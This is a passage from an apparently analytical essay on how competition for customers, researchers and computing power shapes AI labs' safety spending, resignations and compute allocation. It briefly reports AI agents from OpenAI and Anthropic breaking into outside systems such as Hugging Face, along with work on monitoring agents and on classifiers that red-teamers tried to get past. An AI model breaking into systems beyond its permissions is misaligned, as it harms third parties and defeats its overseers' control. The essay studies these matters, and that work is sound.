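Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow too, and everyone can end up better off. Gan finds that the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When one lab slows a little, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose from a catastrophe, which makes them more careful, but each extra month of speed also raises their chances of winning by more. For small changes, the first effect is stronger only if the prize is worth more than three times the value a lab would keep without it when there are three labs, and more than 15 times when there are five.

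The credibility of a safety commitment matters as much as its size. A company can easily cancel a pause it has only announced, but it can't quickly undo a sale of its chips or a contract that gives outsiders control over a launch. Anthropic's delay is only days old, so it's too early to tell whether rivals will follow. Their launch dates and testing times over the next few months would be better evidence than their statements of support.

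Being first may also be worth less than managers think. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and that studies of other industries often find these benefits outweigh those of being first. An article in Lawfare argues that an AI race has no finish line and that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up often helps its competitors catch up. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experiments. A developer might therefore lose less than it fears by letting a rival release a new kind of agent first and learning from how customers misuse it.

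Competition also sometimes rewards safety that customers notice, as it did for the travel agencies in Tsoy's model. The pressure to cut safety should therefore be strongest for practices that delay a launch and protect people who aren't customers. Competition is a weaker excuse for leaving agents easy to hijack, because hijacked agents can harm the developer's own customers.

### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

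If companies would lose too much by slowing down alone, we would expect some of them to ask for rules, and some have. Fudenberg and Koh report that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis voiced their support. They also cite critics who warn that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits.

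The critics have a point about costs. A testing programme that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. A speed limit could also keep the current leaders ahead, because a newcomer can't catch up if it isn't allowed to develop faster than the leader. The finding that a race is safer with fewer firms is convenient for the firms already in it. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since competitors who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices.

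A company can ask for a common rule out of ordinary self-interest. In the example with two developers, each would gain $20 million from a rule that made both wait, without driving any competitor out of business. Bueno de Mesquita argues that real companies may likewise support common constraints because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Both motives can lead a company to make the same speech, so the details of the rules it supports are better evidence. A licence that even the smallest developers had to buy would suit an incumbent that wanted fewer competitors. California's SB 53 instead puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year, which makes it a poor tool for keeping out start-ups. Even a rule that an incumbent wants for selfish reasons may reduce the danger, and that benefit then has to be weighed against the harm to competition.

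### Checking a company that blames its rivals

A company that says "We can't do this alone" may be right, but the claim is also a convenient excuse. An observer can start by asking what a competitor would gain if the company adopted the practice. A four-week delay may send customers to the competitor. Better test records would give the competitor almost nothing, so a company that neglects both practices probably has a problem besides competition.

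Comparing a developer's past launches can help show whether competition shortened testing. If the developer gave testers 28 days when its nearest rival was six months behind, but nine days when the rival was about to launch, competition probably caused the difference. If it gave them nine days both times, competition is less likely to be the reason, unless the developer wrongly believed a rival was close the first time. The observer would need to know what managers believed at the time, which may be recorded in the papers for the meeting that approved the launch.

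It also helps to ask which rules the company would accept if they bound its rivals too. A developer that says it would wait if everyone did should be able to say how long the wait should be, which models it should cover and who should check compliance. It should support that rule in private meetings with lawmakers as well as in public. If it opposes every version that would bind its competitors equally, competition was probably not what stopped it from waiting.

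## Judging what competition for researchers does

Developers compete for researchers as well as customers. Few people know how to build a frontier model, and many of them worry about what such models could do. If they prefer careful employers, companies have a commercial reason to be careful, because it helps them hire.

### Safety as part of pay

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that employers have to pay more for unpleasant work. By the same reasoning, a researcher who would feel uneasy at a careless company may accept less money from a careful one.

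Take the invented safety practice that costs a $400 billion developer $50 million a year and saves it an expected $20 million. Adopting it loses the developer $30 million a year. But suppose the developer employs 600 researchers at $1 million a year each, and each would accept 5% less if it adopted the practice. It would then save $30 million in pay and break even. In general, a practice that costs c and brings other benefits worth b is profitable if

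b + n × w × d > c,

where n is the number of researchers, w is what each would otherwise earn, and d is the share of that pay they would give up.

The 5% is a guess, but pay of $1 million is realistic. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff cost $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 million per employee a year. A 5% saving on total staff costs would be worth about $340 million a year, enough to fund six such practices. It would cover only a small part of the cost of Anthropic's six-week delay, which the pessimistic estimate puts at $2.7 billion a quarter.

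The saving shrinks if some researchers don't care about safety. Suppose 200 of the 600 would not accept any less pay for it. If the company pays everyone the same, it must still offer $1 million to keep those 200, so it saves nothing. If it bargains with each person separately, it saves $20 million and is still $10 million short. Dario Amodei seems to dislike separate bargains. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that he refused to match rivals' offers to individual engineers because this would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues. A company with such a policy would gain mainly by attracting better people for the same money.

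The advantage also depends on rivals being less careful. Once they adopt the practice too, researchers can find it anywhere and don't have to accept lower pay for it. But a company that then dropped the practice alone would have to pay its staff $30 million more to keep them. Competition for researchers could therefore discourage developers from dropping a practice, even though competition for customers gives each of them a reason to.

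Amodei says he has seen practices spread this way. In a passage thezvi quotes, he describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice only to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Other companies could then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, though that mistake would usually do good.

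### Experiments with pay and good causes

Vanessa Burbano tested the basic idea in two experiments published in 2016. She offered short jobs on two online marketplaces and told a random group of workers about the employer's social responsibility before they stated the pay they would accept. Those workers asked for less than the others. On one marketplace, the best performers responded most strongly.

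Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List (2019) set up their own data-entry firm and varied the wage they advertised and whether they described the work as serving a social purpose. The social message attracted more applicants, and the people it attracted were more productive and did better work. A company that pays everyone the same can still benefit from recruiting better workers.

The researchers chose at random who saw which message, so these experiments are good evidence of cause and effect. But the workers were doing brief, modestly paid jobs, and the employer's good deeds didn't delay their own work. An AI researcher may admire safety in general and still resent a four-week test that delays her own model.

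The applicants also had only the employer's word for its good conduct, so an employer could have attracted them with an empty promise. Researchers are harder to deceive for long because they can see whether their own company follows its published rules, which customers usually can't.

### Ahmed and Jia's study of AI principles

In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) looked for the effect in the AI industry. They listed 8,734 firms that held an AI patent or had posted at least five AI job advertisements in 2019. A team of assistants searched the web for each firm's AI principles and found 125 sets, so about 1.4% of the firms had published any.

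Firms that advertised more jobs for AI researchers with PhDs were more likely to have principles. Each one-unit increase in this demand was associated with 22% higher odds of having them. Among the 1,828 firms in the paper's summary table, 4.65% had principles, so a 22% increase in the odds would raise the share to only about 5.6%.

It is also unclear how large a unit is. Ahmed and Jia say they took logarithms of the number of advertisements. If these were natural logarithms, one more unit would mean about 2.7 times as many advertisements, but the highest value in their table, 17.1, would mean that a single firm placed about 27 million in a year. They must have also scaled the figures in some other way, so the 22% is a better guide to the direction of the relationship than to its size.

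Ahmed and Jia attribute the result to bargaining power. Specialists in deep learning, the method behind today's models, were especially scarce. Demand for them predicted that a firm would have principles, again with 22% higher odds per unit. Demand for other AI researchers did not reliably predict this. The pattern fits their explanation, but they don't report testing whether the two effects differ.

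Ahmed and Jia also compared research with patenting. Firms that published more AI research were more likely to have principles, but firms with more AI patents were not. This suggests that working on AI isn't enough to make firms think about its dangers. Ahmed and Jia argue that scientists who publish research campaign for responsible AI, whereas inventors who turn it into patents mostly don't. A simpler explanation is that some firms like to publish, whether papers or principles.

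University ties show a similar pattern. A one-unit increase in papers co-written with university researchers was associated with 28% higher odds of having principles. Hiring from universities that do more research on responsible AI was associated with 19% higher odds, but this evidence is weaker because a link at least that strong would appear by chance about 8% of the time if there were no real link. The hiring measure also rises when a firm hires more AI scientists of any kind, so it does not isolate the effect of what they learned at university.

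Careful firms may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and the main calculations use only 496 observations. More importantly, writing principles takes little effort or money. The texts that Ahmed and Jia collected were very similar, covering the same themes of privacy, transparency, fairness and bias, and a firm could have copied most of its own from a competitor. The study therefore supports the claim that firms say what scarce researchers want to hear, but it doesn't measure whether they spend money or give up sales as a result.

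*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation* (Xiong, 2025) has a similar limitation, because it measures what companies tell investors, which costs even less than writing principles. In the study, large American companies that talked more about responsible AI when presenting their results went on to produce more patents, partly because they invested more in staff with AI skills.

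Ahmed and Jia describe one case in which staff may have cost their employer a great deal. In 2018, after employees protested against Google's work on drone imagery for the Pentagon, the company published AI principles. It then withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion military contract, saying the contract conflicted with those principles. But Google also said it lacked some of the required certifications, so it may have given up only a small chance of winning.

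### Pay offers and staff retention

Some offers are too large for a researcher's preference for a safer employer to matter. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's best people signing bonuses of up to $100 million. That is 2,000 times the yearly sacrifice of a researcher who would accept $50,000 a year less to work at a safer company. OpenAI later announced a $1.5 million bonus to persuade its own staff to stay.

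Amodei said on a podcast that several Anthropic employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", Meta's chief executive. At least two others left for Meta. Those who stayed may have done so for the mission, but they also turned out to have a financial reason. Anthropic's shares rose from $25.91, the price at which selected shareholders could sell in April 2026, to $123.20 on 3 December.

SignalFire, a venture-capital firm, published figures in 2025 that seem to favour careful employers. The retention rates below come from TechRepublic, and the hiring rates come from Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*.

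| Company | Staff still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. A company with 600 researchers that kept 80% of them over two years, instead of 67%, would lose about 39 fewer a year. If each replacement cost $500,000, the company would save nearly $20 million a year.

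Only part of that saving could be a return on safety. Google DeepMind kept almost as many people as Anthropic, and SignalFire attributed some of the movement to Anthropic being "the hot new startup". Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that mission and culture matter more when pay is not hugely different. He also thought engineers want to work on whichever model is currently best. A safety practice that made a company lose its technical lead might therefore drive away more recruits than it attracted.

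The retention figures are also out of date, since they cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026. At least 82% of the current staff therefore joined in those 21 months, when the company was already famous and valuable. These newer employees may care less about its mission than the people who joined when it was small.

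Anthropic apparently worries about this too. Its interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would react if the company abandoned its AI research for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted he would be unhappy, but others who feel the same may have learned to give the answer interviewers prefer.

### What employee shares do

Shares made up about $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.711 billion staff bill for the third quarter. Owning shares gives staff a reason to support any safety practice that has a business case, because it makes the company more valuable, and to oppose one that costs the company money and mainly protects other people. A researcher who joined to reduce the danger to the world can thus acquire much the same financial interests as other shareholders.

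At the end of June, people holding options to buy Anthropic shares could have made $98.2 billion by exercising them and selling the shares at the estimated price. A 1% fall in the share price would have cost them roughly $1 billion, about as much as Anthropic's whole staff would give up over three years by accepting 5% less pay.

About half of that $98.2 billion was the value of options that employees could not yet use. Under a typical agreement, employees who leave lose any equity that has not vested, or become theirs to keep. Those with unvested equity could therefore lose a lot of money if they resigned in protest or were dismissed for criticising the company.

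Once employees have sold some shares, however, they can more easily afford to leave. Anthropic's April offer paid about $4.66 billion to shareholders who sold, including current and former employees. Since the listing, eligible staff have been able to transfer up to 10% of their holdings, and they can transfer another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. If many worried employees have been waiting for money before leaving or speaking out, some may do so in 2027.

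In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a new recruit promised to keep his finances secure enough that he could afford to leave the company or see its shares lose value. He acknowledged that his incentives might still be distorted. A commenter asked why he would take shares at all, since anyone who might have to judge further training unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. A company could meet this objection by paying its safety staff in cash, but they would then miss any gains their colleagues made on shares.

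Employees can also use their power against caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Several of the company's best-known safety researchers apparently did not sign. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees together to overrule the trust that is meant to keep the company to its mission. Whether this power makes the company safer depends on what the employees want.

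### What happens when safety staff leave

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people unhappy with an organisation can either leave or stay and complain, and that leaving can weaken the complaints. The people who care most about a problem may leave first, and those who remain put less pressure on managers.

OpenAI's history fits this. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left by May 2024. One was Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control superhuman AI and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Another former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, later estimated that only about 16 of some 30 employees working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. OpenAI responded by closing Leike's team and spreading its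 work across the company, rather than by strengthening the team.

Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic, which helped a rival and left OpenAI worse off. But the industry still had as many worried researchers as before, and fewer of them worked at the company that worried them. If the least careful developer creates most of the danger, researchers moving in this way could make the world less safe even while it rewards the careful company.

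### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, resigned on 9 February. In his resignation letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complained that the letter contained almost no specifics. Sharma named no practice that Anthropic could have changed in response. The same month, Anthropic removed from its safety framework the commitment to pause even if other firms did not, though nothing in Sharma's letter connects his resignation to that change.

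Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI that week, argued in a *New York Times* essay that advertising in ChatGPT would give the company a reason to manipulate users who had told it their fears and secrets, Scripps News reports. OpenAI began testing advertisements on the day she left, according to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*, so the prospect of losing her was evidently not enough to stop it.

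Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September had a much bigger audience. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a way to raise the company's value. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared that it would as the pressure increased.

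Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for slower development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

This promise, unlike many, led to action. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion on the work over five years. In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk staff. METR can publish its findings without permission. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic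 can remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Coxon's resignation may have hastened the announcement, but it was not the only cause. Four days is very little time to design a programme on this scale, and Infobae also reports that Anthropic had been building its system of outside evaluators since the previous year. Concern had been growing since the summer's break-ins by both companies' models.

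It also would not show that competition for researchers had worked. Anthropic had thousands of staff and could replace one researcher, but it could not easily ignore a post with more than 125 million views. Coxon's influence came mostly from publicity, which a less newsworthy resignation would not attract.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, about the time David Robinson published his essay on leaving OpenAI, the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust"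 beyond what they described in their open letter. OpenAI also said that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers disputed this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, since he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with it for the investigation. He believed he was really fired for warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

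Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers might have broken a legitimate rule while doing valuable work, or OpenAI might have enforced the rule more strictly against people who annoyed it. A log of what each researcher shared, along with evidence of how the company treated other staff who shared similar material, would help settle the question.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from working closely with outsiders, even if OpenAI acted properly. Suppose a researcher with $5 million in unvested shares thinks such work creates a 2% risk of losing them. Her expected loss is $100,000, which she can avoid by sending fewer messages. The researchers warned about this effect in their letter and asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models and support open discussion.

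OpenAI said it agreed with those recommendations, but this conceded little because Altman had already promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI now said it was finalising the contracts and would announce details in the coming weeks. When METR's researchers started work at Anthropic in mid-October, OpenAI had not presented a plan of its own (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*).

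### When staff see leading as a duty

Researchers who care about safety may want their employer to go faster, although the argument so far has assumed that they want it to be more cautious. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) explains why. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and left in about August 2026. He believes that its staff and leaders sincerely want to do good. But if they think Anthropic will handle powerful AI better than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can justify weakening a safety rule that might make it fall behind.

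He thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to make AI more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He cites the removal of the pledge to pause as one example of a safety policy dropped because of competition.

This belief could reverse the effect of safety on pay. In the example with 600 researchers, each would accept $50,000 less if the company adopted a certain practice. But if the practice slowed the company down, and the researchers thought this would let a worse company win, they might demand $50,000 more to stay. The company would then lose $60 million a year by adopting the practice, instead of breaking even.

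Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic's staff have a reason to remain suspicious of OpenAI, because the more they trust it, the harder it is for them to justify racing against it. He admits that he noticed the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left. Such suspicion makes the common rules discussed earlier harder to agree on, because a company that distrusts its rivals will find fault with almost any agreement that might help them.

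Some evidence supports him. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which includes the company's comment after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place". But according to thezvi, Amodei has also conceded that a company can set a good example without being first.

Anthropic's recent conduct is harder to fit into this account. It has let evaluators in, delayed its next training run and moved more than 100 staff towards safety work, and Zarkesh gives it much credit for these decisions. His letter probably didn't prompt the delay, since he published it on 26 November, only four days before Amodei's announcement. He is also one former employee among thousands, and people who still work there may have heard more argument for slowing down than he did.

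### Checking whether recruits care

A company could use its existing hiring records to find out how much its safety practices matter to recruits. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause even if other companies did not is a useful test, because it happened in a known month. If researchers valued the pledge, more of them should have turned down the company's job offers or asked for higher pay afterwards.

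The share price was rising at the same time, which would have attracted people anyway. Comparing safety researchers with a group such as accountants would help separate the two effects, since both receive shares but accountants probably care less about the pledge. Suppose 80% of each group accepted offers before February. If 65% of safety researchers and 80% of accountants accepted afterwards, the decision probably hurt the company's recruitment of safety researchers. If both figures stayed at 80% and pay demands did not change, managers would have little reason to think that restoring the pledge would help them hire.

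Outsiders have less evidence, but Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* offers a daily archive of job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI. An outsider could count how many advertisements mention a particular safety practice, and check whether a company stops mentioning the practice before or after it stops following it.

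## Judging what competition for computing power does

Safety researchers need chips as well as salaries, because a team that studies how a large model misbehaves has to run that model, often thousands of times. Developers compete with one another for chips, and inside each developer the safety team competes for them with the company's other teams.

A frontier developer can use a chip to build stronger models, to serve customers or to do safety work. The true cost of using it for safety is what the more valuable of the other two uses would have brought in, which can be far above or far below the price of renting the chip.

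### What a month of testing costs

Suppose a safety test needs 10,000 chips for a month, or 7.3 million chip-hours, and the developer has already contracted to rent the chips at $2 per chip-hour. It owes the $14.6 million whether or not it runs the test, so the rent is not a cost of testing. The invented figures below show what the test does cost.

| What the chips would otherwise do | Value of one chip-hour | Cost of the test ($ million) |
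|---|---|---|
| Stand idle | $0 | 0 |
| Go to another company that rents them | $2 | 14.6 |
| Serve customers who are waiting | $6 | 43.8 |
| Speed up work on the next model | $8 | 58.4 |

If the test saves the company an expected $20 million, it is worth running in the first two cases but not in the last two. An outsider who knew only the rent would think managers who rejected the test had made a mistake, but they may have rejected it because customers were waiting for the computing power.

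Anthropic has recently been in the lower half of this table. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company as saying that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This ratio includes spending on training compute, so it doesn't show what one more chip would earn, but chips have clearly become much more valuable to the company.

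The leading developers partly caused the shortage themselves. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, and identifies Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Together, the two companies probably used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could still get more by outbidding other users. But if they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. After that, neither could grow much faster than the total except by taking chips from the other.

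### Rationing inside a company

Companies don't always charge their own teams for chips. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers who did not work on language models often had their requests denied or received too little to test their ideas properly. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still got most of the company's compute. The reported refusals and Chen's claim about compute could both be true if the refused projects were small.

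Video and image teams were among those who felt neglected, and the article doesn't cover how safety teams fared. But rationing like this could weaken a safety practice without anyone deciding against it, because an executive can approve a smaller test and still truthfully say that the company tested the model. Suppose a dangerous fault appears once in every 500 runs of a model. Cutting a test from 1,000 runs to 300 would lower the chance of finding the fault from 86% to 45%.

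An observer would learn more from a log of refused requests for computing power, with a note of what the chips were used for instead, than from the safety team's total budget.

### Safety work that uses compute once

Research and pre-release tests use compute once for each model or question, however many customers the company has, so they cost large developers less per user. If the test in the example cost $14.6 million, that would be about 1.5 cents per user for a service with a billion users, but $14.60 per user for a service with a million.

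Safety work that needs computing power competes mostly with experiments, because the final training run for a new model takes only a small part of a developer's research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that this share was about 10% at OpenAI in 2024, or $500 million out of $5 billion, and 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, computer-generated training data and models that were never released. The estimates have wide margins of error, but the pattern held at three very different companies.

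A company can therefore postpone a big training run, as Anthropic did, and still use most of its research chips for experiments, including some that will make the postponed model stronger.

### Safeguards that use compute on every request

Other safeguards run every time somebody uses the model, so their cost grows with sales. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a well-documented example. They are additional AI models that check the conversation for dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon, and block it.

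*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the first version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. This was the lowest figure among the designs compared, and Anthropic had kept it down by building the classifiers from a smaller Claude model. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

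The cost of a filter with a 23.7% computing overhead depends on whether the company can get more chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion. If it could have bought the extra capacity at the same price, the filter would have added $564 million to its costs. Without extra capacity, the same chips would have handled 19% fewer requests, and at average prices Anthropic would have lost $3.1 billion in revenue, more than five times as much. The $3.1 billion estimate is probably too high, because a company short of chips can raise its prices or turn away the customers who pay least.

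A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared four systems, each tested by people who tried to get past it:

1. The older design, with one classifier for what the user writes and another for what the model answers.
2. A single classifier that reads both sides of the exchange together.
3. Two stages, in which a second classifier examines only what the first one passes on.
4. The version for everyday use, also in two stages, whose first stage is a "linear probe".

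A linear probe is a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while generating its answer, so it needs hardly any extra compute. The fourth system used the least compute and was the hardest to get past.

Two stages save so much because few requests reach the second, more compute-intensive one. In an invented example, the probe adds 0.5% to the compute for every request and sends 2% of requests to a second stage that adds 25%. The average overhead is 0.5% + 2% × 25%, or 1%. On Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026, that would be about $24 million instead of $564 million.

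So a company that rejected such a filter as too expensive in early 2025 may have been right then but wrong a year later. The improvement also supports the earlier argument that a firm can gain by waiting for a method to get cheaper. But someone had to build the expensive version first and test it on real conversations. Anthropic paid for that work and published the results, so its rivals can copy the cheaper design without that expense.

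Monitoring a company's own AI agents also takes more computing power as the agents do more. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that OpenAI's agents now do 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. A monitor that reads everything they do uses chips that could have run more agents.

### The 20% that OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to its Superalignment team's research on controlling AI more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept the promise and declined the team's requests for compute. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune's questions. The team did publish an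 experiment in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but a source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

The promised compute would soon have been a small share of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2023, about 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If "secured so far" covered only what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the team was due about 20,000 chips. That would have been 5% of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2024 and little more than 1% by the end of 2025. The team may have been due more, since a company could also count chips it has ordered as "secured". Still, OpenAI seems to have refused the compute when it had the least to spare, and the team no longer existed by the time the promised amount was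 a small share of the total.

### The 5% to 10% that it says it moved

*MIT Technology Review* published an interview with Mark Chen on 30 September 2026 under the headline "We're not going to shoot ourselves in the foot". According to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), he said that OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. The company now monitors all its training runs, whereas before it monitored only models in use.

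If the share applies to the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, it amounts to between 85,000 and 170,000 H100s, roughly what the whole company had when it made the first promise. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the share would cost $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year.

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons for this shift. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and *The New York Times* had reported that, months before the break-in, employees warned executives about poor monitoring during training. Another such incident could have driven customers away.

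OpenAI may also have sacrificed less than usual by giving up the compute. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training for two weeks to make its research systems more secure, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. Days before the interview appeared, it paused training of its latest models again. Chips that can't be used for training have less valuable other uses, so moving them to safety work was probably easier than it would have been with training at full speed. The share of compute that remains in safety work once the large runs are under way will be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities. Chen also said that OpenAI would not take itself far off the frontier.

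### Why outsiders can't check the shares

Anthropic has also published a share, but comparing it with OpenAI's doesn't show which company puts more of its compute into safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. Research probably takes about two-thirds of the company's compute, so this may be about 4% of the total. OpenAI's 5% to 10% is a share of all its compute, but it is only the amount the company moved to safety, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it was already using for that work.

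Anthropic's estimate also covers only one week and relies on its staff's best efforts to label their work. The company told investors that it plans and assesses compute as a whole "rather than by individual workload", so its managers may not have a much better estimate.

Even honest staff find it difficult to label work as safety or commercial, because some of it is both. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it safer and also easier to sell. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see whether a customer is training a model or serving users, but it would struggle to tell a safety experiment from any other. A developer could therefore raise its reported safety share by relabelling some of its existing work as safety.

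Outsiders rarely know the total either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that developers seldom disclose which chips they have, so its researchers estimate this from electricity capacity and spending. They describe many of the estimates as substantially uncertain, especially those for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, which share chips with the rest of their parent companies.

A promise in chip-hours would be easier to check than a percentage, because it doesn't depend on a hidden total. If a firm promised a team 50 million chip-hours in 2027, the team would know whether it had received them. Evaluators with the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic might be able to confirm the number.

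### Whether customers or researchers should give up the chips

Extra compute for safety has to be taken from either capability research or serving customers, and Gan uses a model to compare how much customers lose in each case for the same reduction in danger. The model starts from the same 18-month takeoff period and 75% chance of catastrophe as his model of racing labs, but it has only one lab, which a regulator controls. At full speed, the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers.

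Taking compute from customers immediately worsens their service but doesn't delay new models, whereas taking it from capability research delays every later model. Halving the research share, for example, stretches the 18 months to about 22. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous. In Gan's main scenario, the extra learning time matters more than the longer exposure, and a unit of safety compute taken from research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers.

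But delay also hurts customers. When the period ends, the lab no longer needs its chips for capability research and can use them to serve customers. The more of those chips customers can use, the more they lose with each month of waiting. Gan finds that if customers will have more than 63.5% of the compute afterwards, taking extra safety compute from them does less harm than taking it from capability research. Below that threshold, capability research should give up some too.

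The regulator in the model lets customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months. Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so cutting the customers' share from 45% to 35.2% costs them

1 − √(35.2 / 45) ≈ 11.5%.

They lose more than a fifth of their compute but only about a ninth of its value, because they give up the least important uses first. The table shows what the lab can do with the freed compute.

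| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
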